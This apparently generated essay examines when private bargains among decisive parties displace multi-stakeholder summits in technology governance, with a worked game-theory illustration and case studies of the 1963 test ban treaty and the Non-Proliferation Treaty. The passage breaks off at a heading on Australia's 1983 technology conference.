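# Multi-stakeholder summits and private bargaining between the decisive parties in technology governance

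## Forums, private bargains and how to tell when one displaces the other

Multi-stakeholder summits are large meetings at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern a technology and often adopt a common statement about it. Private bargaining takes place among the few parties who control the technology, before the summit, on its sidelines or instead of it. The two have happened in parallel on nuclear weapons, the internet, cyber espionage and artificial intelligence. If the few parties settle the terms privately, the summit may be only ceremonial, but it may also have given them their subject, their deadline or half of their wording.

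Telling these situations apart takes fairly exact terms, since diplomats use "forum", "stakeholder" and "agreement" loosely.

### Who takes part, and who can stop a decision

A forum is a standing or one-off meeting open to many parties, who discuss a policy and may adopt a common text. A summit is a short forum for heads of government or ministers that usually ends with a declaration. A forum is multi-stakeholder when companies, researchers and civil society can take part alongside governments. Taggart and Abraham describe multistakeholderism as a global norm under which everyone who affects a global public problem, or is affected by it, ought to help address it. This norm concerns who should take part and leaves open who drafts, who votes and who can block. *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance* makes the related complaint that "multi-stakeholder" is too crude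 as a yes-or-no label and that some processes that are not particularly open have adopted it.

A decisive party is an actor whose refusal is enough to stop a decision about the technology from taking effect, even if it had no part in writing that decision. *Constituent Assemblies*, by Elster, Gargarella and colleagues, gives the example of Iceland's attempt at a new constitution, which began in 2010. A twenty-five-member assembly debated for four months, and a major aim of its draft was to end the overrepresentation of rural districts in parliament. Voters approved the proposal in a consultative referendum, but the majority in parliament had an obvious interest in keeping the old arrangement and blocked the reform. Parliament was therefore the decisive party, although the assembly had written the draft.

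A party can hold a formal veto without being decisive. Many forums work by consensus, so any member can block a decision. A country without rockets can use that rule to stop a text about rockets, but the countries that have rockets can sign the same text somewhere else a week later. A country with rockets is decisive because the others cannot bypass it in this way.

A private bargain is an agreement that decisive parties negotiate outside the forum, whether or not they publish it afterwards. A bilateral bargain has two parties. "Tripartite" can describe an agreement among three states or one among a government, employers and trade unions, and only the context shows which a writer means. The difference matters because a state signs for itself, while a union federation or an employers' association signs for members who may not go along. Each party to a negotiation has an outside option, which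 is what it gets if it walks away. A party with a good outside option can wait, and usually gets more in return for staying.

### Giving reasons and trading concessions

People in a negotiation both deliberate and bargain. They deliberate when they give each other reasons that may change minds about which policy is best. They bargain when they trade concessions or threaten to leave, without changing anyone's view of which policy is best. An argument fails if it rests on a false premise, while a threat fails if nobody believes it.

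Elster (1995) argues in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* that secrecy encourages bargaining but improves the quality of whatever deliberation remains. He compares the Federal Convention of 1787, which wrote the United States constitution in secret, with the French constituent assembly of 1789, which debated in front of an audience. Behind closed doors, delegates need not present their demands as the public good, so they move from impartial discussion towards bargaining over interests. But they can also change their minds without losing face, which makes their discussion better. James Madison, a delegate at the convention, said later that members who had committed themselves in public would have felt bound to hold their ground.

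Elster finds both exceptionally fine reasoning and exceptionally hard bargains in Madison's notes, but neither in the French records. The French speakers always argued from the public interest, and many spoke and voted against their convictions because lists of those who opposed radical measures were circulating in Paris.

Two assemblies are weak evidence for a general rule, and these two differed in more than secrecy. Elster and colleagues count about 1,200 members in the French assembly and fifty-five at the American convention, and size alone might explain some of the shouting. The comparison still undermines the assumption that persuasion happens in open meetings, since delegates may give speeches there but change their minds in private conversation.

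### Four things a forum can do

A forum can do four separate things for a policy, and a private bargain may take over some of them and leave the rest.

A forum can set the agenda, by raising a subject that the decisive parties would otherwise have left alone or by fixing a date by which they will need something to show. It can write the text. It can secure commitments, by getting parties to sign or to make promises of their own. And it can monitor those commitments, by collecting reports and publishing which parties have kept them.

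Monitoring can work without any power to punish. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the trade regime that preceded the World Trade Organization, had no enforcement powers before 1995. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) argues that it still helped states to cooperate by making clear what each could expect of the others.

Authorship alone doesn't show whether a private bargain has displaced a forum, though observers tend to look only at that. A forum can lose the drafting to a smaller group and still set the agenda, gather signatures and check compliance. Forums also sometimes write an entire text that no decisive party signs.

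### A test for displacement

We can tell whether private bargaining displaced a forum by asking who wrote the decisive text, what the forum changed in it, and what would probably have happened without the forum.

The decisive text is the one that the decisive parties acted on, which may be an annex rather than the formal declaration. Drafts, dates and memoirs usually establish who wrote it. Comparing the draft that those parties brought with the text that the forum adopted shows what the forum changed. A change is substantive if it alters what a party must do, may do or receives, so friendlier wording in the preamble does not count.

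The third question is the hardest because nobody can observe what would have happened without the forum. The better evidence is indirect. It comes from what the decisive parties were doing before anyone called the meeting, whether they had already tried and failed to agree, and how they handled a similar subject that had no forum. An organiser's claim of credit is weaker evidence. Even good evidence can establish only a probability. Elster and colleagues face the same problem with constitutions, where what happens inside committees and political parties is hidden and the causal account of a final document may remain incomplete.

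Cases fall into a few outcomes, depending on the answers. Displacement means that the decisive parties settle the decisive text outside the forum and the forum changes nothing of substance in it. In the clearest cases, the forum never handles the text. Endorsement without change also counts as displacement, because the forum adopts the decisive parties' text without shaping its terms, though its signatures may extend those terms to more parties. Amendment means that the decisive parties bring a text and the forum changes its substance. Preparation means that the forum produces no decisive text, but a later private bargain draws on its drafts, definitions or the working relationships that negotiators formed there.

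Elster and colleagues draw a similar line for constitutions, between informal bargaining that "prepares the ground for" the formal process and bargaining that "substitutes for" it. Their example of the first is the Round Table Talks of 1989 in Poland and Hungary, between the communist governments and the opposition. Their example of the second is Nepal's constitution of 2015, where the real negotiators largely bypassed the assembly. Argentina in 1994 falls somewhere between the two. The government and the opposition made a pact, and Congress turned it into a law that limited what the constituent assembly could write. In all four countries the small group met before or alongside the formal body. In technology governance the forum may equally come first and the bargain years later, so the order alone shows little about whether one displaced the other.

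The answer to the third question can reverse a conclusion that the first two seem to settle. Two summits might each adopt, unchanged, a text that two governments wrote. In the first case, the governments had agreed months earlier and attended for the publicity. In the second, they had been deadlocked for years and settled only because the summit was three weeks away and neither wanted to arrive with nothing. Authorship and amendments are the same in both cases, but the forum set the agenda only in the second, where there would probably have been no text to endorse without it.

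### Why decisive parties negotiate apart

Part of the reason is that the number of pairwise deals grows much faster than the number of parties. If each of n parties has to reach an understanding with every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Two parties make one pair, three make three, eighteen make 153, and the 193 members of the United Nations make 18,528. Stone and colleagues make the same point about trade, where a world of bilateral treaties would be slow and expensive. Small groups have only a limited advantage, because a forum that works on one common text spares its members most of those pairwise deals. Large groups use forums for that reason. Two decisive parties have only one relationship to settle, so they do not need a forum.

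Secrecy also makes private bargaining attractive. As Elster argues, an offer that nobody outside has heard of is easy to improve or withdraw.

A small group also has more to trade. According to Elster, the Spanish constitution of 1978 rested on issue linkage, the exchange of a concession on one subject for a concession on another. The role of the Church, the autonomy of the provinces and economic policy were all open at once, so each side could give way where it cared less, and the result commanded wide agreement. In Czechoslovakia in the early 1990s, no other issue was big enough to trade against the future of the federation, and the country broke up. A forum with a mandate for a single technology is closer to the Czechoslovak position, since its delegates have no tariffs or territory to offer, whereas two governments that meet alone can bargain over their whole relationship.

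None of this guarantees a deal. In August 1789 three leaders of the French assembly privately offered Jean-Joseph Mounier, who led a more moderate group, an absolute veto for the king and a second chamber if, among other things, the king gave up the right to dissolve the assembly. Mounier refused, by his own account because he would not make concessions on a matter of principle. Elster adds that he may have doubted whether the three could deliver their votes, and that later historians think he was confident of winning in the open assembly. The assembly rejected both the absolute veto and the second chamber, so Mounier had misjudged his outside option, which was to take the matter to the forum.

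Finally, leaving the forum removes other parties' vetoes. Under a consensus rule, a member that is not decisive can hold up a text until it gets something it wants, perhaps on an unrelated matter. When two parties bargain privately, only they can veto the agreement. They still depend on anyone else whose conduct matters to the result, so they have to know how few parties are enough.

### The smallest workable group

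The smallest workable group is the fewest parties who would gain from an agreement even if nobody else joined. The economist Thomas Schelling states the idea most clearly in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). He begins with ice hockey players who went without helmets because the others did, although one said they would all wear them if the league made them. He then generalizes to n people who each face the same yes-or-no choice about whether to restrain themselves. Each does better by not restraining himself, whatever the rest do, but is better off the more the others restrain themselves.

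In that situation, people who restrain themselves are better off than if nobody had, but only if at least k of them do so, where k is some number greater than one. If k equals n, an agreement is worth signing only if it includes everybody. If k is smaller than n, the members of a partial coalition of at least k people still benefit, "though resentful of the free riders", who do even better by staying out.

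Whether an agreement benefits its members sometimes depends on how many parties stay outside it. Schelling notes that if enough ships hunt whales without limit, whalers who limit their catch will gain nothing from doing so, however many of them there are. A lighthouse for the same whalers, by contrast, needs only enough contributors to spread the cost.

Mancur Olson, another economist, had earlier described a "privileged group", in which at least one member gains enough from a common good to supply it alone. Scholars of international relations took this up in the 1970s as the theory of hegemonic stability. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, summarises the theory's claim that a reliable supply of free trade depended on a distribution of power among states like the one inside a privileged group. Stone and colleagues list the political scientist Duncan Snidal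 among several critics who showed formally that collective action did not require a dominant state, and that such a state might even hinder it. Two or three large states may therefore be able to supply a common good together, though whether small-group diplomacy achieves this in practice is disputed.

### An illustration with ten parties

This example uses invented numbers to show the mechanism. Ten parties carry on a risky activity. A and B each account for 45% of it, and the other eight account for 1.25% each. Every party gains 10 times the total share of the activity that the parties hold back, and each party that holds back also loses 6.

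| Who restrains | Share held back | Net result for A and B | Net result for each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0 each | 0 |
| A alone | 45% | A: −1.5; B: 4.5 | 4.5 |
| A and B | 90% | 3 each | 9 |
| The other eight | 10% | 1 each | −5 |
| All ten | 100% | 4 each | 4 |

A and B are the smallest workable group. Neither gains by acting alone. The eight lose heavily if they act without A and B, and even A with all eight behind it comes out at −0.5, because 55% is not enough to cover a cost of 6. A and B are therefore both decisive, and the eight are not, even as a bloc.

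A and B also have little reason to bring in the eight small parties. Full membership would raise A and B from 3 to 4 each, a joint gain of 2, but lower each small party from 9 to 4, a joint loss of 40. A and B would gain far too little to compensate the small parties for joining.

The illustration differs from Schelling's model in one respect. His people are identical, so k is just a headcount. He allows a party of double weight to count as a coalition of two, but only if it affects the others twice as strongly and is affected twice as strongly by them. In the illustration, A affects the others 36 times as much as a small party does but gains no more than a small party from restraint, so it matters which parties join as well as how many.

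### Why the pair needs monitoring

A and B both gain from their agreement, but each has a reason to break it. If A cheats while B keeps its word, A gets 4.5 without bearing the burden of restraint, compared with 3 if it had complied, and B ends up with −1.5. B has the same incentive, so in a single round both would cheat.

The bargain can still hold if the two face the same choice round after round and any cheating, once discovered, ends the agreement for good. A values a gain in the next round at δ times the same gain now, where δ is its discount factor. At δ = 0.9, the later gain counts for nine-tenths as much. Honest restraint is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ), while cheating is worth 4.5 once and nothing afterwards. The agreement holds if 3/(1 − δ) is at least 4.5, which requires a δ of at least 1/3.

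If detection takes two rounds, the cheat collects 4.5 twice before the collapse, so the condition becomes δ² ≥ 1/3 and δ must be at least 0.58. If detection takes four rounds, δ must be at least 0.76. Slow detection therefore excludes parties that are only moderately patient, such as a government with an election coming.

This is a small version of a result that Stone and colleagues prove for a larger model, in which one leading state demands a level of effort from a coalition of unequal states. They model an international institution as an investment that lets states change course every period instead of every other period, so a state that cheats gets one period of free riding before punishment instead of two. As a result, smaller and less committed states find it worthwhile to join, and the leader can ask more of everyone.

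Schelling remarks that discipline usually depends on whether one can monitor individual choices or only the total. Two large parties have an advantage when only the total is visible. A knows its own conduct, so it can work out from the total roughly what B is doing, because the other eight are too small to change the total much. In a group of ten equals, a bad total would show each party that somebody had cheated, but not which of the other nine it was.

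### When the pair's share shrinks

Suppose the technology spreads, so that A and B fall to 30% of the activity each and the other eight now have 5% each. If only A and B restrain themselves, they hold back 60% of the activity, gain 6 and lose 6. Their net gain is 0, so a bargain between the two alone is no longer worthwhile.

Adding one 5% party is enough to make the agreement worthwhile, since it raises the share to 65% and each of the three members nets 0.5. But each of the eight small parties would rather another one joined, because the seven that stay out get 6.5 each. The one that joins also has a strong incentive to cheat. Cheating would bring it 6 for a round, against 0.5 for complying, so it needs a discount factor of at least about 0.92 to keep complying. A grand coalition of all ten is worth 4 to each member and looks more stable, since a small member that cheats collects 9.5 and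 a discount factor of 0.58 would be enough to deter it. However, this assumes that the other nine would respond by abandoning an agreement still worth 3.5 to each of them, which a small member might reasonably doubt.

Stone and colleagues build this doubt into their model as a separate condition, and it leads to one of their less expected findings. The larger the leading state, the less anyone believes it would stop its own contribution to punish a minor defector, so the minor states free-ride. As the leader declines, more states cooperate, but less deeply. In their simulations, the other states' combined size stayed at 2 units while the leader's size rose from 0.65 to 1. In worlds with many small states, the average coalition shrank from 0.88 to 0.64 units as the leader grew, while the effort the leader demanded rose from 1.80 to 2.86.

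Both the illustration and the simulations connect the spread of a capability with wider agreements, but for different reasons. In the illustration, A and B only break even by themselves, so they need another member to gain anything. In the model, a weaker leader asks for less, so more states can take part. The simulated result also depends on a rule that every member makes the same effort. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that quotas tailored to each country could bring everybody in, but they set this aside as unrealistic. Their model is theoretical and has one leader where the illustration has two, and Stone and colleagues say they had not yet verified the link between a larger leader and deeper cooperation.

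### What the numbers leave out

The ten-party calculation assumes that restraint places the same burden on a very large party as on one with 1.25% of the activity. If the burden were proportional to activity, the small parties would be much easier to recruit. The calculation also treats A and B as single decision-makers, ignoring the companies, ministries and voters within them, and has them negotiate over only one issue, so they cannot link issues.

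It also assumes that the outsiders don't respond. If A and B hold back and the eight outsiders take up some of what they gave up, the benefit shrinks. A and B break even if the outsiders replace a third of it and lose if they replace more, which is the same problem as in whaling. A and B might instead exclude anyone who does not contribute from the benefits. In Stone and colleagues' model, a leader that can do this easily has no free riders, since every state then prefers to join, and the largest leaders are the most inclined to do it.

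The illustration's most serious omission is harm to outsiders, all of whom gain more from the bargain than A or B does. Real bargains can harm outsiders, for example by closing a market to them or denying them the technology. If the deal between A and B also imposed a loss of 10 on each of the eight outsiders, each would end up with −1. A and B would still sign, because their own gains would be unchanged, but the ten parties together would be 2 worse off than with no agreement. A veto for the eight would have stopped the deal, and escaping that veto is one of the reasons A and B left the forum.

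## Nuclear arms control: the eighteen-nation committee and the nuclear powers, 1962–1968

The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which met in Geneva from March 1962, worked on two of the main nuclear treaties of the 1960s, with very different results. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain moved the test ban talks from the committee to Moscow, where they reached agreement in ten days. Four years later the two superpowers brought the committee a draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they had written in private, then changed several articles at other governments' request. The committee had almost the same members both times, so its design does not explain the difference.

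### The committee and its members

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the committee's composition in 1961, and the UN General Assembly then endorsed it. Five members came from NATO (Britain, Canada, France, Italy and the United States) and five from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact (Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Poland, Romania and the Soviet Union). The other eight belonged to neither alliance: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). Only governments had seats, so the committee was not a multi-stakeholder forum.

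France, one of the four countries that had tested a nuclear weapon by 1962, never took its seat on the committee, though its diplomats consulted informally with the other Western delegations. It had begun testing in February 1960 and, according to the State Department's official history, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, meant to continue until there was agreement on nuclear disarmament.

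The American and Soviet delegates were the permanent co-chairmen, so the two most powerful members also ran the meetings. The committee's three nuclear powers, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, also discussed the test ban in a subcommittee without the other members. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Tenth Meeting* (1962) is headed "private" and lists only those three delegations and two UN officials.

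### The deadlock over inspections

Governments could detect nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water from outside the testing country. Underground explosions were harder to identify because a small one could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States and Britain therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor, but Soviet leaders regarded such inspections as a cover for spying. The three governments had argued about this at their own conference in Geneva from October 1958 to January 1962, and the dispute continued in the new committee.

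When India asked the General Assembly in late 1961 for a ban on all nuclear tests, without inspections, the Kennedy administration replied that the right way to proceed was "a treaty among the countries that can test nuclear devices". The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an overview of the American records, quotes this reply.

On 16 April 1962 the eight non-aligned members offered a compromise in a joint memorandum. It proposed using national observation posts instead of the international network the West had requested, with an international commission of scientists to assess the data. If the commission could not explain an event, its members could visit the site at the invitation of the government concerned. The sponsors did not settle whether that government had to invite them. The minutes of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament show a British delegate pressing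 the Soviet side on whether an invitation "may" or "will" follow. Valerian Zorin, for the Soviet Union, had said only that an invitation would be possible in individual cases and that his government would be the one to issue it.

The American delegation also used the ambiguity. Four weeks after the memorandum appeared, it explained its tactics to Washington in the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*. It had addressed every statement on the test ban to the memorandum without giving up any of its own position, and presented these statements as "mere tentative explorations". The Soviet Union claimed to accept the memorandum as a basis for negotiation, so the Americans shifted the argument to whose interpretation was right. This discouraged the eight sponsors from interpreting their own text. The delegates worried that the Soviet side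 might produce a draft treaty based on the memorandum and leave them without instructions.

The telegram is good evidence that the eight affected how the superpowers presented their positions, and fairly good evidence that they had not yet affected the positions themselves. The West later accepted national ownership of the control posts, as the memorandum suggested, but the Soviet Union had also been demanding this.

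The dispute then narrowed to the number of inspections a year on Soviet territory. Kennedy's (1963) *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* gives the Western figures for 1962, and a joint letter by Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, gives the figures for April 1963.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Before the autumn of 1962 | 12–20 | 3, later none |
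| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| 15 July 1963 | Still required for a full ban | None |

Part of the trouble came from a misunderstanding. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had discussed the number of inspections informally with Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. Khrushchev believed that Dean had offered to accept between two and four inspections, but Dean insisted that he had mentioned only eight to ten. Khrushchev therefore thought that he had accepted an American offer, while Kennedy thought that the Soviet Union had merely gone back to an old figure of its own. Macmillan wondered whether he had added to the confusion, recalling in *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16* that he had casually mentioned figures from twelve down to three in Moscow in 1959. Informal talks make it easy to suggest a number,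 but the two sides may later remember different ones.

A compromise on five inspections would not have completed the treaty, because the two sides still disagreed about the size of the area that inspectors could search, who would serve on the teams and what kind of tremor would justify a visit. Khrushchev wanted to fix the quota first and said the rest would follow, while Kennedy and Macmillan wanted to settle those details first.

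### The decision to leave Geneva

On 16 March 1963 Macmillan wrote to Kennedy about how to break the deadlock. He considered offering five inspections through the Geneva delegations but feared that a public refusal "would be very bad politically for you", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the letter. He preferred a meeting of the three leaders or a personal envoy such as Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow.

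A month later the two men put a version of this to Khrushchev. Their joint letter, printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), offered "private tripartite discussions". They argued that neither side could change its position on the numbers under the existing procedure, because it would concede a point of substance without getting a finished treaty in return. This is close to Elster's argument that secrecy makes concessions easier, but here the participants were making it about their own negotiation. The two men also borrowed the non-aligned delegations' idea of a quota covering several years, which inspectors could use more flexibly than an annual one.

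Khrushchev agreed on 30 April to receive an envoy, and Kennedy announced the Moscow talks on 10 June. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, the decision came from private exchanges among the three leaders, and few people in the American government knew of it beforehand.

At that point the stated aim was still a ban on all tests. A partial ban was one of several options when American officials met on 13 June, and some of them doubted its value. But 34 US senators had already backed one at the end of May, according to a short history of the test ban by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev publicly offered to ban tests in the air, in outer space and under water. He had turned down a similar Western proposal the previous summer.

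### Ten days in Moscow

When the talks opened on 15 July, Khrushchev told Harriman and the British envoy, Lord Hailsham, that he would allow no inspections, which ended any hope of a full ban. The negotiators turned to a draft partial ban that the Americans and British had submitted in Geneva on 27 August 1962. The Soviets accepted all but two clauses. One permitted peaceful explosions in the three environments if the parties agreed to them, and the other let a party withdraw if another country's test threatened its security.

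In *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*, Harriman and Fisher told Washington they would "trade off Article II for agreement on Article III". The Americans then gave up the provision for peaceful explosions, and the Soviet side accepted a withdrawal clause.

They dropped much more to get a quick result. Underground tests remained legal unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had wanted a non-aggression pact alongside the test ban but stopped making it a condition. Harriman played down the spread of nuclear weapons once his hosts showed no interest. Khrushchev also let the drafters remove France from the list of original signatories. At lunch in London on 12 July, Macmillan had already agreed that they should try to conclude a test ban untied to other issues, as Harriman (1963) reported in *Telegram From the Embassy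 in the United Kingdom*.

The three delegations initialled the treaty on 25 July and their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. It took effect on 10 October, once all three governments had ratified it.

By the displacement test, the private bargain displaced the forum. No article of the treaty can be traced to the delegations the three powers had left out of their talks. The United States and Britain wrote the draft, and Soviet objections led to the changes. The idea of an atmospheric ban predated the committee, since Kennedy and Macmillan had proposed one in September 1961. The eight had concentrated on verifying underground tests, which the treaty did not cover, so the verification machinery they had proposed was not needed.

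The committee did help to prepare the bargain in a small way. The Soviet side had known the August draft for eleven months, and the negotiators could start from its articles. The State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17* shows that Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet delegate in Geneva, led his country's drafters in Moscow. According to the State Department's history, the long years of discussion had "greatly reduced areas of disagreement", but the committee had existed for only sixteen months of those eight years.

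Other governments could join the treaty, but any amendment needs the consent of all three original parties. In 1988 six countries, including Mexico, Indonesia and Yugoslavia, proposed extending the ban to underground tests, and enough parties supported them to force a conference in January 1991. The United States said it would block the amendment.

### The hotline

While the three leaders were arranging the Moscow talks, the American and Soviet delegations in Geneva agreed to set up a communications link between their governments. The United States had proposed rapid communications between heads of government in an outline disarmament treaty submitted to the committee in April 1962. The Soviet Union added a similar provision to its own draft in July, but only as part of a general disarmament programme. The Cuban missile crisis in October made the need more obvious. In December the United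 States suggested the link as a separate measure in a working paper for the committee.

On 20 June 1963 Tsarapkin and his American counterpart, Charles Stelle, signed a memorandum that set up a telegraph circuit between Washington and Moscow, with a radio circuit in reserve. The *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow* (1963) placed the signing "at the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Conference", where both men were delegates, but this overstates the other members' role. The American and Soviet governments agreed on the terms between themselves, and only they had to build the line.

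According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, both proposals of 1962 would also have connected the heads of government with the UN Secretary-General, but the memorandum of 1963 narrowed the link to the two capitals. The idea had circulated in the committee, and the negotiators had met there, but after the Cuban missile crisis the two governments would very probably have agreed on a hotline without it.

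### How the superpowers drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States gave the committee a draft in August 1965 and the Soviet Union produced a rival one in September. They disagreed mainly about West Germany, which might have gained shared control of nuclear weapons through a joint NATO force.

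In November 1965 the General Assembly adopted five principles that the committee's eight non-aligned members had drafted for the treaty. The treaty was to have no loopholes, strike an acceptable balance between the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear states, be a step towards disarmament, contain workable provisions to make it effective, and leave regions free to create nuclear-free zones. The principles were not binding, but they gave other governments a published standard for judging the superpowers' drafts. The United Nations later used the "acceptable balance" as a heading when it sorted the committee's debates by subject.

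The superpowers then did most of the drafting alone. In late 1966 Gromyko, US Secretary of State Dean Rusk and a few of their officials worked out the central bargain. Nuclear states would not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and non-nuclear states would neither receive nor make them. The United States gave up the idea of a NATO force owning nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union tolerated existing arrangements that kept American weapons in Europe under American control.

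On 24 August 1967 the co-chairmen submitted identical drafts as separate documents, leaving Article III, on safeguards, blank. Safeguards are inspections and accounts that check whether a country is diverting civil nuclear material to weapons. The Soviet Union wanted the IAEA to run them. Several of America's allies wanted to keep their existing inspections under Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency.

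The superpowers revised the text on 18 January and 11 March 1968, and again on 31 May while the General Assembly was debating it. The Assembly commended the treaty on 12 June, and states began signing it on 1 July.

### What the non-nuclear states gained

| Subject | August 1967 | Final text | Main revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards (Article III) | Blank | IAEA safeguards on civil nuclear material in non-nuclear states, which may negotiate them singly or as a group | January |
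| Peaceful uses (IV) | A right to civil nuclear energy and to exchange information | Also exchange of equipment and materials, and a duty on those able to help others | January, May |
| Peaceful explosions (V) | Preamble only | Nuclear states share the benefits at low cost | January, May |
| Disarmament (VI) | Preamble only | All parties must negotiate in good faith | January, March |
| Nuclear-free zones (VII) | Preamble only | The right to create them has its own article | January |
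| Reviews (VIII) | One conference after five years | More at five-year intervals if a majority asks | March |
| Duration (X) | Unlimited | 25 years, after which the parties decide on an extension | January |

Mexico prompted several of these changes. In September 1967 it proposed articles on peaceful uses, peaceful explosions, disarmament and nuclear-free zones. Its disarmament article would have obliged the nuclear states to negotiate in good faith towards specific goals, including ending all tests, ending weapons production and eliminating stockpiles. The co-chairmen kept the duty to negotiate but dropped most of the specific goals. In March, at Sweden's request, they added that the arms race should end "at an early date". Mexico acknowledged the "obvious limits" to what the nuclear powers could accept in a speech that a Canadian delegate later read back to the Eighteen-Nation Committee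 on Disarmament.

Article VI is a substantive but weak change. It sets no date and requires no specific reduction, and a government can negotiate in good faith for decades without giving up a warhead.

The limit on duration, which Italy had pressed for, had more effect. Because the parties had to decide in 1995 whether to keep the treaty, the non-nuclear states still had something to bargain with. The parties extended the treaty indefinitely, but together with that decision they adopted a programme that called for a comprehensive test ban by 1996.

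### What they did not get

The treaty contains no promise to defend non-nuclear states against a nuclear attack, or to refrain from using nuclear weapons against them. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain offered a Security Council resolution instead. The treaty also does not require the nuclear states to open their civil plants to inspectors, although the United States and Britain volunteered to do so in December 1967. Brazil and India wanted to keep the right to build nuclear explosives for engineering work, but the treaty forbids this because such a device would also serve as a bomb.

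The United Arab Republic's delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that there was another gap, because a non-nuclear party could help a non-nuclear country outside the treaty obtain nuclear weapons. The final text restricts exports of nuclear material that is not under inspection, but it does not generally ban such help. As with the test ban, amendments need the approval of every nuclear state in the treaty.

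The General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The IAEA lists Brazil, Burma and India among the abstainers, so three of the committee's eight non-aligned members did not support a treaty they had spent years discussing.

### Whose signatures the powers needed

The most obvious explanation for the difference between the two treaties is that the superpowers needed other governments to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty far more than they needed them to sign the test ban. The test ban restrained the three countries that wrote it. They considered it worth having even though France and China refused to join, so an agreement among the three was enough. A non-proliferation treaty with only those three members would have been nearly pointless, because it was meant to restrain everyone else.

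The ratification rules fit this explanation well. The test ban took effect once the three nuclear powers that had drafted it ratified it, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the same three and forty other states. American diplomacy also fits. On the day the identical drafts appeared, the State Department sent its *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) to most of its posts in Africa, Latin America, East Asia and the Near East, with a request for support. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), American intelligence had warned that as many as fifteen countries had reasons to acquire nuclear weapons.

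However, the Americans also wanted other countries to sign the test ban. Some of the officials who met in June 1963 thought its main purpose was to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and doubted it would work. The Americans still made no concessions to the non-nuclear states, probably because most of those states would sign without any. A country with no plans to test gave up very little by signing and got less fallout in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required the same countries to give up nuclear weapons permanently and admit inspectors. So the number of signatures the powers needed mattered less than how reluctant other governments were to sign.

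#### Pressure from allies

The committee may not deserve the credit for all these revisions, because allied governments had other ways to reach Washington. West Germany had no seat in the committee and did not belong to the United Nations, but it was the country the Soviet Union most wanted the treaty to bind. NATO's (2000) collected documents include a memorandum for a North Atlantic Council meeting about the treaty on 24 May 1967, three months before the committee received a draft.

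The US arms control agency's internal history, declassified by the State Department (2018), gives 44 pages to two rounds of allied consultations and only five to the committee's session of February and March 1967. Page counts are a crude measure, especially since the committee was still waiting for a treaty text. But another part of the history (State Department, 2018) has entries on a "NATO impasse" and on letters between President Johnson and the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, under safeguards.

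Allied pressure probably explains most of Article III, including the right to negotiate safeguards as a group, which suited the Euratom countries. It also helps to explain the limit on the treaty's duration, although Italy could press for that as a committee member as well as an ally. It is a poor explanation for the articles on disarmament and nuclear-free zones, which Mexico proposed in Geneva. The allies, like the other states, had influence because the treaty needed their participation, and without West Germany it would have been worth little to the Soviet Union.

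#### The vote in the General Assembly

The superpowers also wanted a large majority in the General Assembly. The revisions of 31 May strengthened the language on peaceful uses and added a reminder of the UN Charter's rule against the use of force. They came after the committee had submitted its report, so they reflect the Assembly's influence rather than the committee's. The superpowers might have made the January revisions to win Assembly votes too, and if they had skipped the committee and gone straight to the Assembly, many of the same governments would have made the same demands there.

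That reduces the committee's contribution but does not eliminate it. Mexico and Sweden had followed the subject for years and could suggest wording that the superpowers might accept. This would have been harder in an assembly of more than 120 states with a few weeks to spare. The result was still only amendments, for which the allies and the Assembly shared responsibility.

#### How little the concessions cost

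The weak disarmament clause suggests that the committee's influence was limited, though it is also what one would expect if the superpowers were conceding as little as possible to win signatures. They could not easily offer different concessions to different countries, because everyone signed the same text. Sweden and Mexico accepted the terms. India wanted protection against China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964, and the right to conduct its own peaceful nuclear explosions, but the superpowers were not prepared to concede that much. India never signed, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device that it described as a peaceful explosive.

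## Australia's 1983 technology conference and the bargains between government, unions and industry

Unlike the nuclear powers, which had to win over other governments, the new Australian government had to win over its own country's unions and companies in 1983. The Labor Party had made a wages agreement with the union movement before it took office. In April it held a large economic summit, by September it had a plan for the steel industry, and at the end of that month it brought scientists, companies and unions to Canberra for a National Technology Conference. The wages agreement and the steel plan took effect, but the technology strategy that came out of the conference was still a discussion draft two years later. The bargains and the conference mostly dealt with different decisions, so the difference in outcomes is weak evidence that the bargains displaced the conference.

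### The Accord

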